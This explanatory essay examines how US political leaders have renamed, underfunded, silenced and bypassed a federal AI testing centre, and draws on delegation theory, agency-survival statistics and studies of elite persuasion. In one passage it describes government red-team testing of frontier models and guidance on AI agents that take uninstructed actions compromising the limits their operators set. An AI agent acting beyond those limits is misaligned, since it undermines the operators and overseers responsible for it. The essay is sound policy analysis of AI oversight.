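# How political leaders support, redirect or weaken official AI safety bodies

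## Official AI safety bodies and how politicians can change them

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced AI systems for dangers. On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that CAISSI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

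The centre had not been abolished, and it still had a budget and a list of tasks. It is an oversight body, a public organisation that tests, monitors or regulates an activity. Like many such bodies in AI, it can test and advise but cannot give orders. It therefore depends on the politicians above it, who can strengthen it, rename it, limit what it says or bypass it, often without a vote in the legislature. Leaders also talk in public about how powerful AI is and what should be done about it. The question here is how far that talk affects what happens to these bodies.

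The American centre has had three names. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It got its present name after President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026. Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". According to Gulf News's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, the new term keeps the old one's statutory definition for now, so "SI systems" in an official document means the same systems as "AI systems" did before.

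### How voluntary testing works

In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives the institute's scientists access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, before releasing it to the public. The scientists then try to make the model do harmful work. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page tells staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. In a cyber test, the scientists check whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In a biological or chemical test, they check whether it would give real help to somebody building a weapon.

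The centre also works on loss of control, though that page does not list it among its examples. An AI agent carries out a long series of steps by itself, and may take steps nobody asked for. On 16 October 2026 the centre published guidance on such cases with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the guidance concerns agents whose significant, uninstructed actions compromise the limits their operator set. If a hostile outsider tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat it as instructed. Testing for uninstructed actions is hard. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that when an agent books a flight, older methods check only whether the final booking is right, and an evaluator who does not go through every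 step can miss a bad mistake.

How test results are used depends on who sees them. Developers can fix faults before release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's documentation for its GPT 5.6 model and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found. Officials can use the results to decide whether the government should act. Everyone else learns of them only if the institute publishes them, as it did with its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists among its news.

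No federal statute requires American companies to hand over unreleased models, so access usually depends on the developer's consent, and the centre signs agreements with developers to get it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

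The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out how a wider voluntary scheme should run. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets that threshold using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, under terms that protect its intellectual property, and can help to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Federal leverage therefore rests on incentives and partnership, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation concludes in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

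The German technology site heise online questioned the word "voluntary", calling the developers "voluntold" in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. There is some truth in this. The testers have no coercive powers of their own, but they are part of the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in the same month. A company deciding whether to cooperate therefore had reason to know that the department could use such powers.

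Consent matters much less once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run), as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, because anyone can then download and test the model. At the other extreme, the testing programme that New York State launched in November 2026 can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, as Engadget notes in *New York will independently test AI models*. Government institutes are finding faults that companies then report in their own documentation, so the Federation of American Scientists overstates the case in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) when it argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. But those institutes also depend on companies to give them access.

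### What each kind of body can compel

Testing institutes cannot compel anyone to act. Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the American centre. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence, partly because it works closely with other agencies and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. This kind of influence depends a good deal on who holds which job.

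A regulator is backed by law. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests with dummies, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. New York's RAISE Act places modest legal requirements on AI developers. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the act doesn't give the state access to unreleased models.

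An advisory committee gives an opinion when a leader asks for one. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which cannot require a company to hand over a model or an agency to follow its advice.

A White House task force draws its power from the president. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that they have 120 days to examine risks and recommend what the federal government should do, and that they will also look for better ways to respond to AI incidents using existing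 powers. Such a task force can coordinate agencies. It has no legal power of its own over companies, but some of its members run agencies that do.

### Seven ways to change a body without abolishing it

Political leaders can usually change or reduce a testing institute's work without closing it. The American centre provides an example of each of the usual methods.

1. Appointments and dismissals: in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his time as director, Transformer reports.
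2. Budget: Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, as much as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop, in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.
3. Name and mandate: when the Commerce Department dropped "Safety" from the name in 2025, it also adjusted the centre's priorities to make it industry's main contact in government, as the research-policy group SSTI noted.
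4. Permission to publish: in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, by Transformer's account.
5. Reporting line: in October the White House was planning to bring three of the centre's senior officials under two presidential aides, according to CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information.
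6. Exclusion from decisions: the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, and Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.
7. Creation of a rival: the June order gave the NSA the leading part in judging models' cyber capabilities, which the centre also tests.

Congress controls the funding, but the executive can use the other six methods. This is largely because the centre has no statutory basis, meaning that no law establishes it or sets out its duties. Only the legislature could change such a law.

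Some ways of weakening a safety body are easy to miss, such as keeping its funding flat or leaving its top job vacant. The US centre's funding has not risen even though AI models have become far more capable. The Associated Press puts that funding at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times as much as the centre, but it includes a loan from a government technology fund in the centre's total, which comes to about $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. The centre also lacks a full-time head. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre alongside his main job.

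A new name, however, can attract a lot of attention and change very little. Much of the centre's 2025 task list remains nearly word for word in the November 2026 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office that month, and the department said that existing programmes would continue as before. The 2025 renaming mattered more because the priorities also changed.

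The wording of an order can exclude a safety body from a decision. The June order lists NIST's director among the officials to consult on the scheme as a whole, but it leaves NIST off the list of people to consult when the NSA's director determines the threshold for a covered frontier model.

It is harder to tell whether a change in the reporting line weakens a body. A White House official told The Information that the move was planned because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people think being nearer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, while critics expect its decisions to become politicised. Testing these views would mean checking whether the centre's findings change, which is difficult when few are published.

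A second official body can also work with the first. The centre and the NSA's own Super Intelligence Security Center wrote the October guidance with CISA, and it asks companies to share information about incidents with both centres, The Vanguard USA reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Private evaluators may be stronger competitors to the centre than another official body. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing has left if the largest companies set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms.

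### Rejecting advice, directing work and suppressing findings

Critics of a government often use "interference" for quite different kinds of conduct. One kind is openly rejecting advice. Suppose an institute reports that a model can break into hospital networks, and a minister lets the developer release it anyway because its defensive uses seem worth more. The institute's finding remains unchanged and public, and the minister has to answer for the choice. The administration was also open about refusing mandatory licensing in the June order. It explained in the first paragraph that it does not want to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation.

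Directing the work means choosing what the body studies, which governments routinely do with public laboratories. When NIST announced its May 2026 agreements, it said the centre had renegotiated earlier ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. The centre's task list also includes looking for back doors in adversaries' systems. The risk is that scientists who never get to study a danger will have no findings about it, so a leader can use direction to much the same effect as suppression, even if everything the body publishes is true.

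Political interference, in the strict sense, means altering or hiding what experts found, or punishing them for it. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the centre's findings could be "altered or muted" in deference to the technology industry, but its report contains no example of an altered finding.

The halt in publication is a more borderline case, and it is less complete than "stopped publishing" suggests. The centre put its name to the October guidance, and in late November NIST still listed the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Either the halt began after that assessment or it has exceptions. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre, and Congress had been asking since August why the reports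 had stopped. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, complained that officials were not publicly explaining such important decisions. Without a stated reason, outsiders have no good way to tell whether officials are being cautious or suppressing findings.

Burns's removal after four days was a use of the appointment power, whether or not it was legitimate. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. It looks like punishment, but in four days he can hardly have produced a finding to be punished for.

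### Endorsement and the party label

An endorsement is a public statement by a political leader that a risk is real, or that a body or remedy deserves support. A body that cannot compel anyone needs such statements more than a regulator does. Companies deciding whether to share an unreleased model, and scientists thinking of leaving a much better-paid job to join the testers, will want to know whether the testers have political backing. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science and technology official, told a House committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" because such scientists are hard to recruit. The committee had already voted unanimously to advance Obernolte's bill, which includes $20 million a year.

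The drawback of a leader's support is that it ties the body to the leader's party. A 2025 order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required Trump's officials to immediately review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's revoked executive order on AI. More than a year later, the White House order of June 2026 still opened with the constraints that "the prior administration" had placed on developers. A testing centre created under Biden was bound to look like part of his AI policy, but it survived, with the word "safety" dropped from its name.

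The bill to put the centre into law has some support from both parties, which should weaken the label. Obernolte is a Republican, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed his proposal for $100 million. But people who endorse a body may also want to run it. Under the plan of October 2026, the centre's three senior staff would report to two White House officials, one of whom is Kratsios.

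## Why governments keep or remake expert bodies: theory and survival statistics

Political scientists mainly use delegation theory to explain why leaders keep expert bodies. A leader who relies on experts makes better-informed decisions, but the experts may have different goals from the leader's. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) describes this trade-off for a legislature that can either set a policy itself or leave it to an agency or committee with expertise in the subject. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran used the same trade-off in *Delegating Powers* (1999) to explain how much discretion the US Congress gives agencies.

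Leaders should therefore prefer experts whose goals resemble their own. Bendor, Glazer and Hammond call this the ally principle in *Theories of Delegation in Political Science*.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a leader has to decide how strictly to treat a new AI model. The best policy for the leader is equally likely to be three steps stricter or three steps looser than the leader's first guess. In models of delegation, the loss from a mistake is usually the square of its size, so a leader who acts alone on that guess has a loss of 3², or 9. A testing body knows exactly how dangerous the AI model is, but it always pushes policy two steps further than the leader would like. Relying on the body reduces the loss to 2², or 4, so the leader keeps it.

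Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones, which assumes the leader is risk-averse. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz 2004) found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion. In the example, a leader who counts the size of a mistake without squaring it still keeps the body, because the loss is 3 without the body and 2 with it.

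An election can change whether a leader keeps the body, even if nobody there changes their views. Suppose the next leader wants every policy two steps looser than the last leader did. The body now pushes policy four steps away from what the leader wants, a loss of 16, so the leader would rather close it and accept a loss of 9. Appointing a new director who is only one step away would be better still, with a loss of 1.

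If the first leader now announces publicly that the new models are safe, there is a 0.5 probability that the body's published results will contradict the announcement. A contradiction would mean a loss of 12 in embarrassment and reduced support, so the expected loss is 6. Added to the existing 4, this brings the total for relying on a body that publishes to 10. Keeping the body but stopping it from publishing leaves the total at 4. The leader therefore likes testing without publication best (4), then abolition (9), then testing with publication (10).

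This is a problem for people who want openness, because a legal duty to publish could lead the leader to abolish the body if nothing else protects it. If the legislature imposes that duty, the leader can no longer choose silent testing and does better by abolishing the body. An extra loss of 2 for closing the body would be enough to protect it here, because the leader would then lose 11 by abolishing it. Without a duty to publish, the leader would allow open testing only if they lost more than 6 by silencing the body and more than 1 extra by closing it.

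Small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. If the loss from a contradiction is still 12, open testing beats abolition whenever the probability of a contradiction is below 5/12, or about 42 per cent, so leaders whose claims are sound have less reason to close the body. A published result that supports the announcement might also benefit the leader. If that benefit were worth 4, the loss from open testing would be 8, and it would again beat abolition.

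The model assumes that one leader makes one decision and that tests never miss anything. It omits legislatures, courts, leaks and later elections. It also treats the body as setting policy, whereas most AI bodies only advise. A leader who knows an adviser's bias can correct for it, provided the adviser reports honestly. (Getting honest reports from a subordinate is a separate research problem, which Bendor and colleagues also survey.) The model counts only the leader's losses. Under silent testing, the leader may learn that an AI system can break into hospital networks while the hospitals are not told, and the model ignores any harm to them. The halt to the American centre's publications looks like silent testing, but the model cannot show whether embarrassment was the motive.

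### Protecting a body from the next government

Politicians who create an agency know that their opponents may one day control it. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) sets out the usual argument that office-holders who fear losing power insulate their agencies so that their policies outlast their time in office. They might give an agency's heads fixed terms, put a board in charge, or place the agency outside the president's departments.

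Two accounts of why politicians insulate agencies date from 1989, and Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, summarises both. Terry Moe argues that those in power use the agency's structure to keep out those who win power later. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast treat the structure as a promise by politicians not to interfere with the agency themselves once it exists. Both accounts assume that the structure lasts. If the next government can abolish the agency, insulation protects very little and the promise means little.

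The problem should be worse in Britain, where one party usually controls both the government and the House of Commons, and no separately elected president can block it. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, point out that an arm's-length body can make a government's commitments believable only if something other than a legislative veto restrains the government from abolishing it. They suggest that the restraint is reputational. A government that abolishes a regulator signals to investors that it may go back on its word, and one that abolishes an expert adviser suggests that it has stopped listening to evidence.

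### Blame, reputation and the cost of closing

R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters punish losses more readily than they reward gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. An official body can take some of the blame for them. Greasley and Hanretty, citing the political scientist Christopher Hood and others, list blame shifting among the common explanations for delegation and note that politicians often cannot give such explanations in public.

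For a regulator, this theory predicts that ministers will keep their distance while things go well and reorganise the body after a disaster. The American government did something similar in 1989, when it abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board after the savings and loan crisis and divided the board's regulatory work among other bodies. Ministers can less easily shift blame onto a testing institute that only advises, because it makes no decisions. If it published a warning before an accident, the warning counts against the minister. Blame avoidance therefore gives leaders another reason to prefer private advice.

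Daniel Carpenter's work on agency reputation predicts that a body is harder to close if outsiders trust it. He and George Krause define reputation as beliefs about an organisation's "capacities, intentions, history, and mission", held across several audiences (quoted in Greasley and Hanretty). A new body has few such audiences, and its successor would have to earn their trust from the start.

Britain's Food Standards Agency contradicted ministers and survived. A Labour government set it up in 2000 to restore public confidence after a decade of food scares. Early on, the agency declined to support ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food. It also survived the 2010 election, although press reports said the new Conservative-Liberal Democrat government was considering abolishing it. That government did take away its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food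 was what it was sold as. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to those changes. Greasley and Hanretty think the need for credibility saved the agency. That seems plausible, though the ministers it contradicted were not part of the government that cut its powers.

In the 1970s, Eugene Bardach and Peter deLeon began the study of policy termination, which looks at what it takes to end something government already does. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, draw on their work and give three main causes of termination: an agency fails, its political opponents gain power, or agencies compete for scarce money. To close an agency, the government also has to pay for severance and relocation, placate the people the agency served, and often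 offer other politicians something in return for their support.

An agency's work usually continues after the agency closes. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. In 1996 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that dismantling her department would save little in the long term and cost more in the short term. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but termination researchers had often reached the same conclusion. They would expect governments to close organisations far more often than to give up tasks.

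### Three predictions about age

In an older theory, the economist Anthony Downs argued that an agency is most at risk just after its creation and becomes steadily safer as it gains clients and allies. Moe's theory seems to imply the reverse, that founders protect a new agency and the danger grows as their coalition falls apart.

Carpenter and Lewis expect an agency's risk of closure to rise and then fall. In their model, politicians learn about an agency from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closure is costly and practically irreversible, so they have good reason to wait for more evidence before closing an agency that might be sound. The risk therefore starts low and rises as bad news arrives. It falls once politicians have closed the agencies that did badly, leaving mostly those with better records.

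### How survival statistics work

To test such predictions, researchers calculate a hazard rate, the chance that a body will close in a given year if it has lasted until then. Suppose a government founds ten bodies at different times, and two close in their first year and two more in their second. The hazard rate is 2 out of 10, or 20 per cent, in the first year and 2 out of 8, or 25 per cent, in the second. The rate rises even though the same number close each year, because fewer bodies remain in the second.

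Six bodies remain. Three of them are exactly two years old when the study ends, so nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call such cases censored, and every AI institute that still exists is one. Of the other three bodies, one closed in its third year, so the hazard rate for that year is one in three. The estimated chance of lasting three years is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.67, or 40 per cent. Leaving out the censored bodies would give 2 survivors out of 7, or 29 per cent. Assuming they all survived a third year would give 5 out of 10, or 50 per cent.

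### American agencies

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, was the first to test systematically the common belief that American agencies live for ever. He compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that very few had died. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put the loss at 15 per cent of the 1923 agencies. Lewis reports it as 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or about 6 per cent. Both figures probably count the same deaths against different totals, since 27 is 15 per cent of about 180.

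Both figures are too low for agencies in general. An agency created in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither year's list, so the method misses short-lived agencies. Kaufman also counted only agencies inside executive departments, and he admitted that his selection favoured continuity.

Lewis avoided the first problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of terminated agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997 the government had terminated 251 of them, or 59 per cent. (The article gives 62 per cent, but *Bureaucratic Deaths* in Wilson Quarterly gives the correct figure.) The data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so the average termination rate was a little under 4 per cent a year.

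An agency's hazard rate was about 67 per cent higher when the sitting president came from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The rate was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. A new majority in the House of Representatives mattered little by itself. The risk was greatest when an agency was created while one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, and the other party later controlled both. Lewis puts that increase at 236 per cent, apparently by adding the separate percentages. Multiplying the effects, as his type of model requires, gives nearly five times the risk. For an agency with a yearly risk of 3 per cent, a president from the other party would then raise the risk to 5 per cent, and a complete change of party control would raise it to between 14 and 15 per cent.

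In one of his examples, President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, ended the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose cotton price predictions had angered members of Congress. Its survey of a Mississippi community had also angered Southern conservatives, and a powerful farm lobby had long opposed the bureau. Because it had so many opponents, it is hard to know how much the cotton predictions contributed to the decision to end it.

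Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. Carpenter and Lewis later removed temporary agencies, corrected some entries, and separated agencies created by presidential executive order from those created by departmental order. Their estimates imply that, compared with agencies created by presidential executive order, the yearly risk of ending was about 65 per cent lower for statutory agencies and about a third lower for those created by departmental order. The law itself probably explains some of the statutory agencies' advantage, since a president cannot repeal a statute alone. But Congress also tends to write laws for agencies it already supports, and that support would help them survive anyway. The statistics cannot fully separate the effect of the law from the effect of that support.

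Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk of termination for the 398 agencies in their data rose with age and then fell, rather than declining steadily as Downs expected. Their summary puts the peak at five years, but their conclusion puts it at twelve, and a year-by-year estimate could not distinguish the risk in year two from that in year five. The evidence for the early rise is weaker than for the later decline, because the difference between years one and five only just passes the loosest conventional test of significance. The most cautious reading is that agencies are not much safer at five years than at one, and that the risk tends to fall after the first decade or so.

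The same study found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large. This fits the idea that closing an agency costs money at first, and goes against the common claim that agencies are more likely to close in hard times. The effect shrank once the study accounted for how many new agencies the government was creating, and in one of three models it was no longer statistically significant.

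Boin and colleagues tested how much design matters in a narrower group, the 63 federal bodies founded in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. All began in the same economic crisis under the same party, so differences in their founding conditions matter less. Nineteen lasted five years or less, while 20 lasted at least fifty, and 16 still existed in 2007.

Bodies founded by law had lasted 37 years on average, and the rest 23. The eight created by executive or departmental order averaged eight and a half years. Emergency relief bodies also averaged about eight years, so temporary work may explain that short lifespan just as well as legal form does. The study concludes overall that design matters but that its effects change as a body ages.

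The New Deal bodies also show that a body's own founders may drop it once the emergency has passed. A Democratic president and Congress closed 83 per cent of those that died. Roughly half of all 63 were gone within twelve years, before a Republican president or Congress could close them.

*Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) examined whether adapting helps agencies survive. It followed 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, of which 74 came to an end, and recorded every change in their official mission statements. Agencies that changed their mission before any new law required it were more likely to be terminated. Waiting for the legislature to act and then responding seemed safest. An earlier working paper on the same agencies, *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* (Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn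 and colleagues), found no significant effect of adaptation either way. The 2016 finding should not carry much weight, because it depends so heavily on how the analysis is done.

### British bodies

In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies, the units that deliver services for government departments, between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers made their mark by terminating agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. How well an agency performed against its targets did not affect its risk of termination, and replacement agencies did no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that relied less on money from the government budget had some protection.

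Greasley and Hanretty studied 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, 420 of which ended. They expected governments to be more likely to close bodies founded by ideologically distant governments. The effect was close to zero, which surprised them because British governments face so few obstacles to closing bodies. A government's own ideology did matter. Right-wing governments closed more bodies at ordinary levels of public debt, but closures rose more sharply with debt under left-wing governments.

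The two results can both be true. James and colleagues looked at changes of minister as well as changes of government, and a minister may want to replace what a predecessor from the same party created. Executive agencies are also closer to ministers than arm's-length bodies, which are meant to be independent.

Greasley and Hanretty offer another explanation for their result, which is that bodies may follow a new government's wishes closely enough that it has no need to close them. If so, a high survival rate would be weak evidence of independence, which matters a good deal for AI. In the worked example, a leader who loses nothing by silencing a body has no reason to abolish it, and anyone counting closures would conclude that the body was safe.

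Their results for different kinds of body are less encouraging for scientific advisers. Compared with bodies set up to represent consumers or other groups, regulators had about half the risk of termination in a given year. Expert bodies had about a quarter less risk, but that difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Executive public bodies and non-ministerial departments (government departments without a minister in charge) had just over half the risk of advisory bodies. These results should be treated with some caution because the two authors disagreed about the purpose of roughly one body in four when they first classified them separately.

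### When a new name counts as an ending

Researchers use different rules to decide when a reorganised body is still the same body. Kuipers and colleagues note that Lewis's rule may have pushed his death rate up, while Kaufman may have been too conservative. Whether the American AI testing centre counts as the same body depends on the rule used, because in 2025 it got a new name and new priorities but stayed inside NIST.

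| Study | What counts as an ending | The US centre in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | The boundary around the group disappears | Survives |
| Lewis | The agency closes with all its functions, or its name, location and functions all change | Survives |
| Boin and colleagues on the New Deal | The body closes, merges or splits; a new name with some new functions is not enough | Survives |
| Greasley and Hanretty | The body closes, merges, splits or otherwise breaks with its public identity | Probably ends |

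The British rule follows from reputation theory. Greasley and Hanretty argue that renaming a body erases its reputation with its audiences. That claim is too strong for the American centre, which kept its staff, agreements and parent agency. Companies that had already worked with its testers knew they were dealing with the same organisation. The rule may fit the general public better, since few people would connect the centre's three names.

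A literature review by Kuipers and others proposes dropping the language of life and death and studying "transitions" instead. That would suit AI bodies well, because none of the seven ways of changing a body without abolishing it would count as a death under most of these rules. A centre could lose its director and its right to publish and still be recorded as surviving.

### Applying the averages to AI institutes

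The American centre survived the 2025 change of government, although these studies suggest it was in serious danger. It began under a Democratic president with a Republican House, and in 2025 it faced a Republican president and a Republican Congress. On Lewis's estimates, the unfriendly president and the unified government together would roughly triple its yearly risk. It also has no statute protecting it.

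One survival proves little, because even a body facing a 15 per cent risk has an 85 per cent chance of surviving the year. The larger problem is that the centre differs in kind from the organisations in the data. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government manual. The centre mainly tests and advises, and it is a small unit inside a larger agency. The British data are a closer match, since 47 per cent of the yearly observations concern advisory bodies, but they end in 2008 and come from a different system of government.

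The comparison is harder still because the AI institutes are only about three years old, so their record covers only the early years, for which the American evidence is least clear. There are also only a handful of them, and they are not independent tests, because governments founded them at about the same time in response to the same technology, and a single accident or a sudden jump in what AI can do could affect them all at once. AI risks also change so quickly that a minister may have good reasons to change an institute's tasks after two years, whereas such a change would be odd for a body that inspects grain.

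The closest American counterpart may be the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on the effects of science and technology. Although the office was firmly established in law, a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Carpenter and Lewis report that the leadership presented the closure as a way to save money, and that many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care.

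Even for older agencies, the research is less settled than the precise percentages make it appear. A later article by Boin and co-authors describes the results on organisational design and adaptation as inconclusive. Greasley and Hanretty used annual budget speeches to place each government on a left-right scale, but neither they nor Lewis tested the effect of what leaders said about a body's own subject. These studies therefore do not show whether boasting about AI or promising to control it changes a body's chances of survival. The nearest evidence comes from James and colleagues, who found that ministers were more likely to terminate their predecessors' agencies when the media were paying attention. Media attention is a rough substitute for what leaders say, but the finding suggests that being well known can put a body at risk.

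## What a leader's public claim does to public belief and to officials

Studies of agency survival leave out what leaders say, but other researchers have tested whether people change their views because a politician has taken a position. If a leader's reassurance makes people less worried, fewer of them will object when the government weakens an oversight body. If the body's evidence can persuade people even when the leader contradicts it, the leader has more reason to stop it from publishing.

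### Letters from state legislators

Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, ran an unusually realistic experiment in which eight Democratic state legislators in one Midwestern state wrote to their own voters. They began in 2013 with one legislator. Interviewers asked 1,210 voters in his district about four of his less popular positions, and the researchers dropped the 64 who already agreed with him on all four. They randomly assigned the rest to receive either no letter or a letter on official notepaper in which the legislator took positions that the recipient had opposed or had no opinion about. A week later, interviewers reached 395 of these voters for what looked like an unrelated telephone survey.

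The researchers scored each answer as 1 for agreeing with the legislator, 0.5 for being undecided and 0 for disagreeing. The letter raised the average score by 0.063, which is equivalent to one recipient in eight moving up one step, from disagreeing to undecided or from undecided to agreeing. Only a little over half of the recipients remembered getting anything from the legislator that year, so the effect on those who read the letter was probably larger.

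This first letter contained short arguments, so voters might have been responding to those arguments or simply to their legislator's position. In 2014 the researchers tried to separate these explanations with seven more legislators and 17 issues, including the minimum wage and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. Some voters got a letter that didn't mention policy. Others got a letter that stated the legislator's position with little more than a general assurance that it would do good. A third group got a letter with the same position and several sentences of argument.

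The letter with almost no argument raised agreement by 0.039, equivalent to about one voter in thirteen moving up a step. The letter with the arguments raised it by 0.022, which could be chance. The difference between the two letters could also be chance, so the arguments may have helped a little or not at all. Voters also didn't think less of a legislator who took a position they had opposed. The results rule out a fall in approval of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

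Broockman and Butler conclude that voters often defer to a politician's judgement without hearing reasons. If so, public opinion restrains politicians less than textbook accounts of democracy assume. But the changes were small and measured after a week, and the second interview reached only 33 per cent of voters in the first study and 41 per cent in the second. All eight legislators belonged to the same party. The letters were about policies, which voters can judge by their own values, whereas "this AI model is safe" is a factual claim that a test could contradict. Butler said in WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014) that he would expect larger effects from a president or a member of Congress, but the experiment included neither.

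### A president on both sides of an issue

It is hard to measure how far people follow a president, because a Republican who agrees with a Republican president may have already held the same view. Barber and Pope (2018) got round this problem in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* by using actual statements from Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on a range of issues. Someone with firm conservative principles should reject the liberal statements, while a party loyalist should accept either kind.

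Many Republicans behaved like loyalists, following Trump in either direction. Those most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, self-described conservatives, and people who knew little about politics. In BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, Pope described Trump as "a bit of a weathervane" on certain issues. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* notes that the same research also found an effect among Democrats for Barack Obama, though the evidence for Trump was stronger.

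People can follow a party leader and still be persuaded by evidence. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* reports a large survey experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often influenced people more than the message did. But the message was just as persuasive whether or not their leader contradicted it, so they seem to have treated the two as separate pieces of information.

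Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president's reassurance lowers his supporters' concern about AI by ten points and a testing institute's report raises it by four. Supporters who encounter both end up only six points less concerned, so the report still offsets part of the reassurance. On this evidence, a leader gains something by silencing an expert body even when his supporters trust him far more than they trust the experts.

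### Experiments on attitudes to AI

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a real leader's statement changes what people think about AI risk or regulation, so there seems to be no study of Trump's statements on AI comparable to those above. Several experiments come close, but each either omits the leader or doesn't measure a change in belief.

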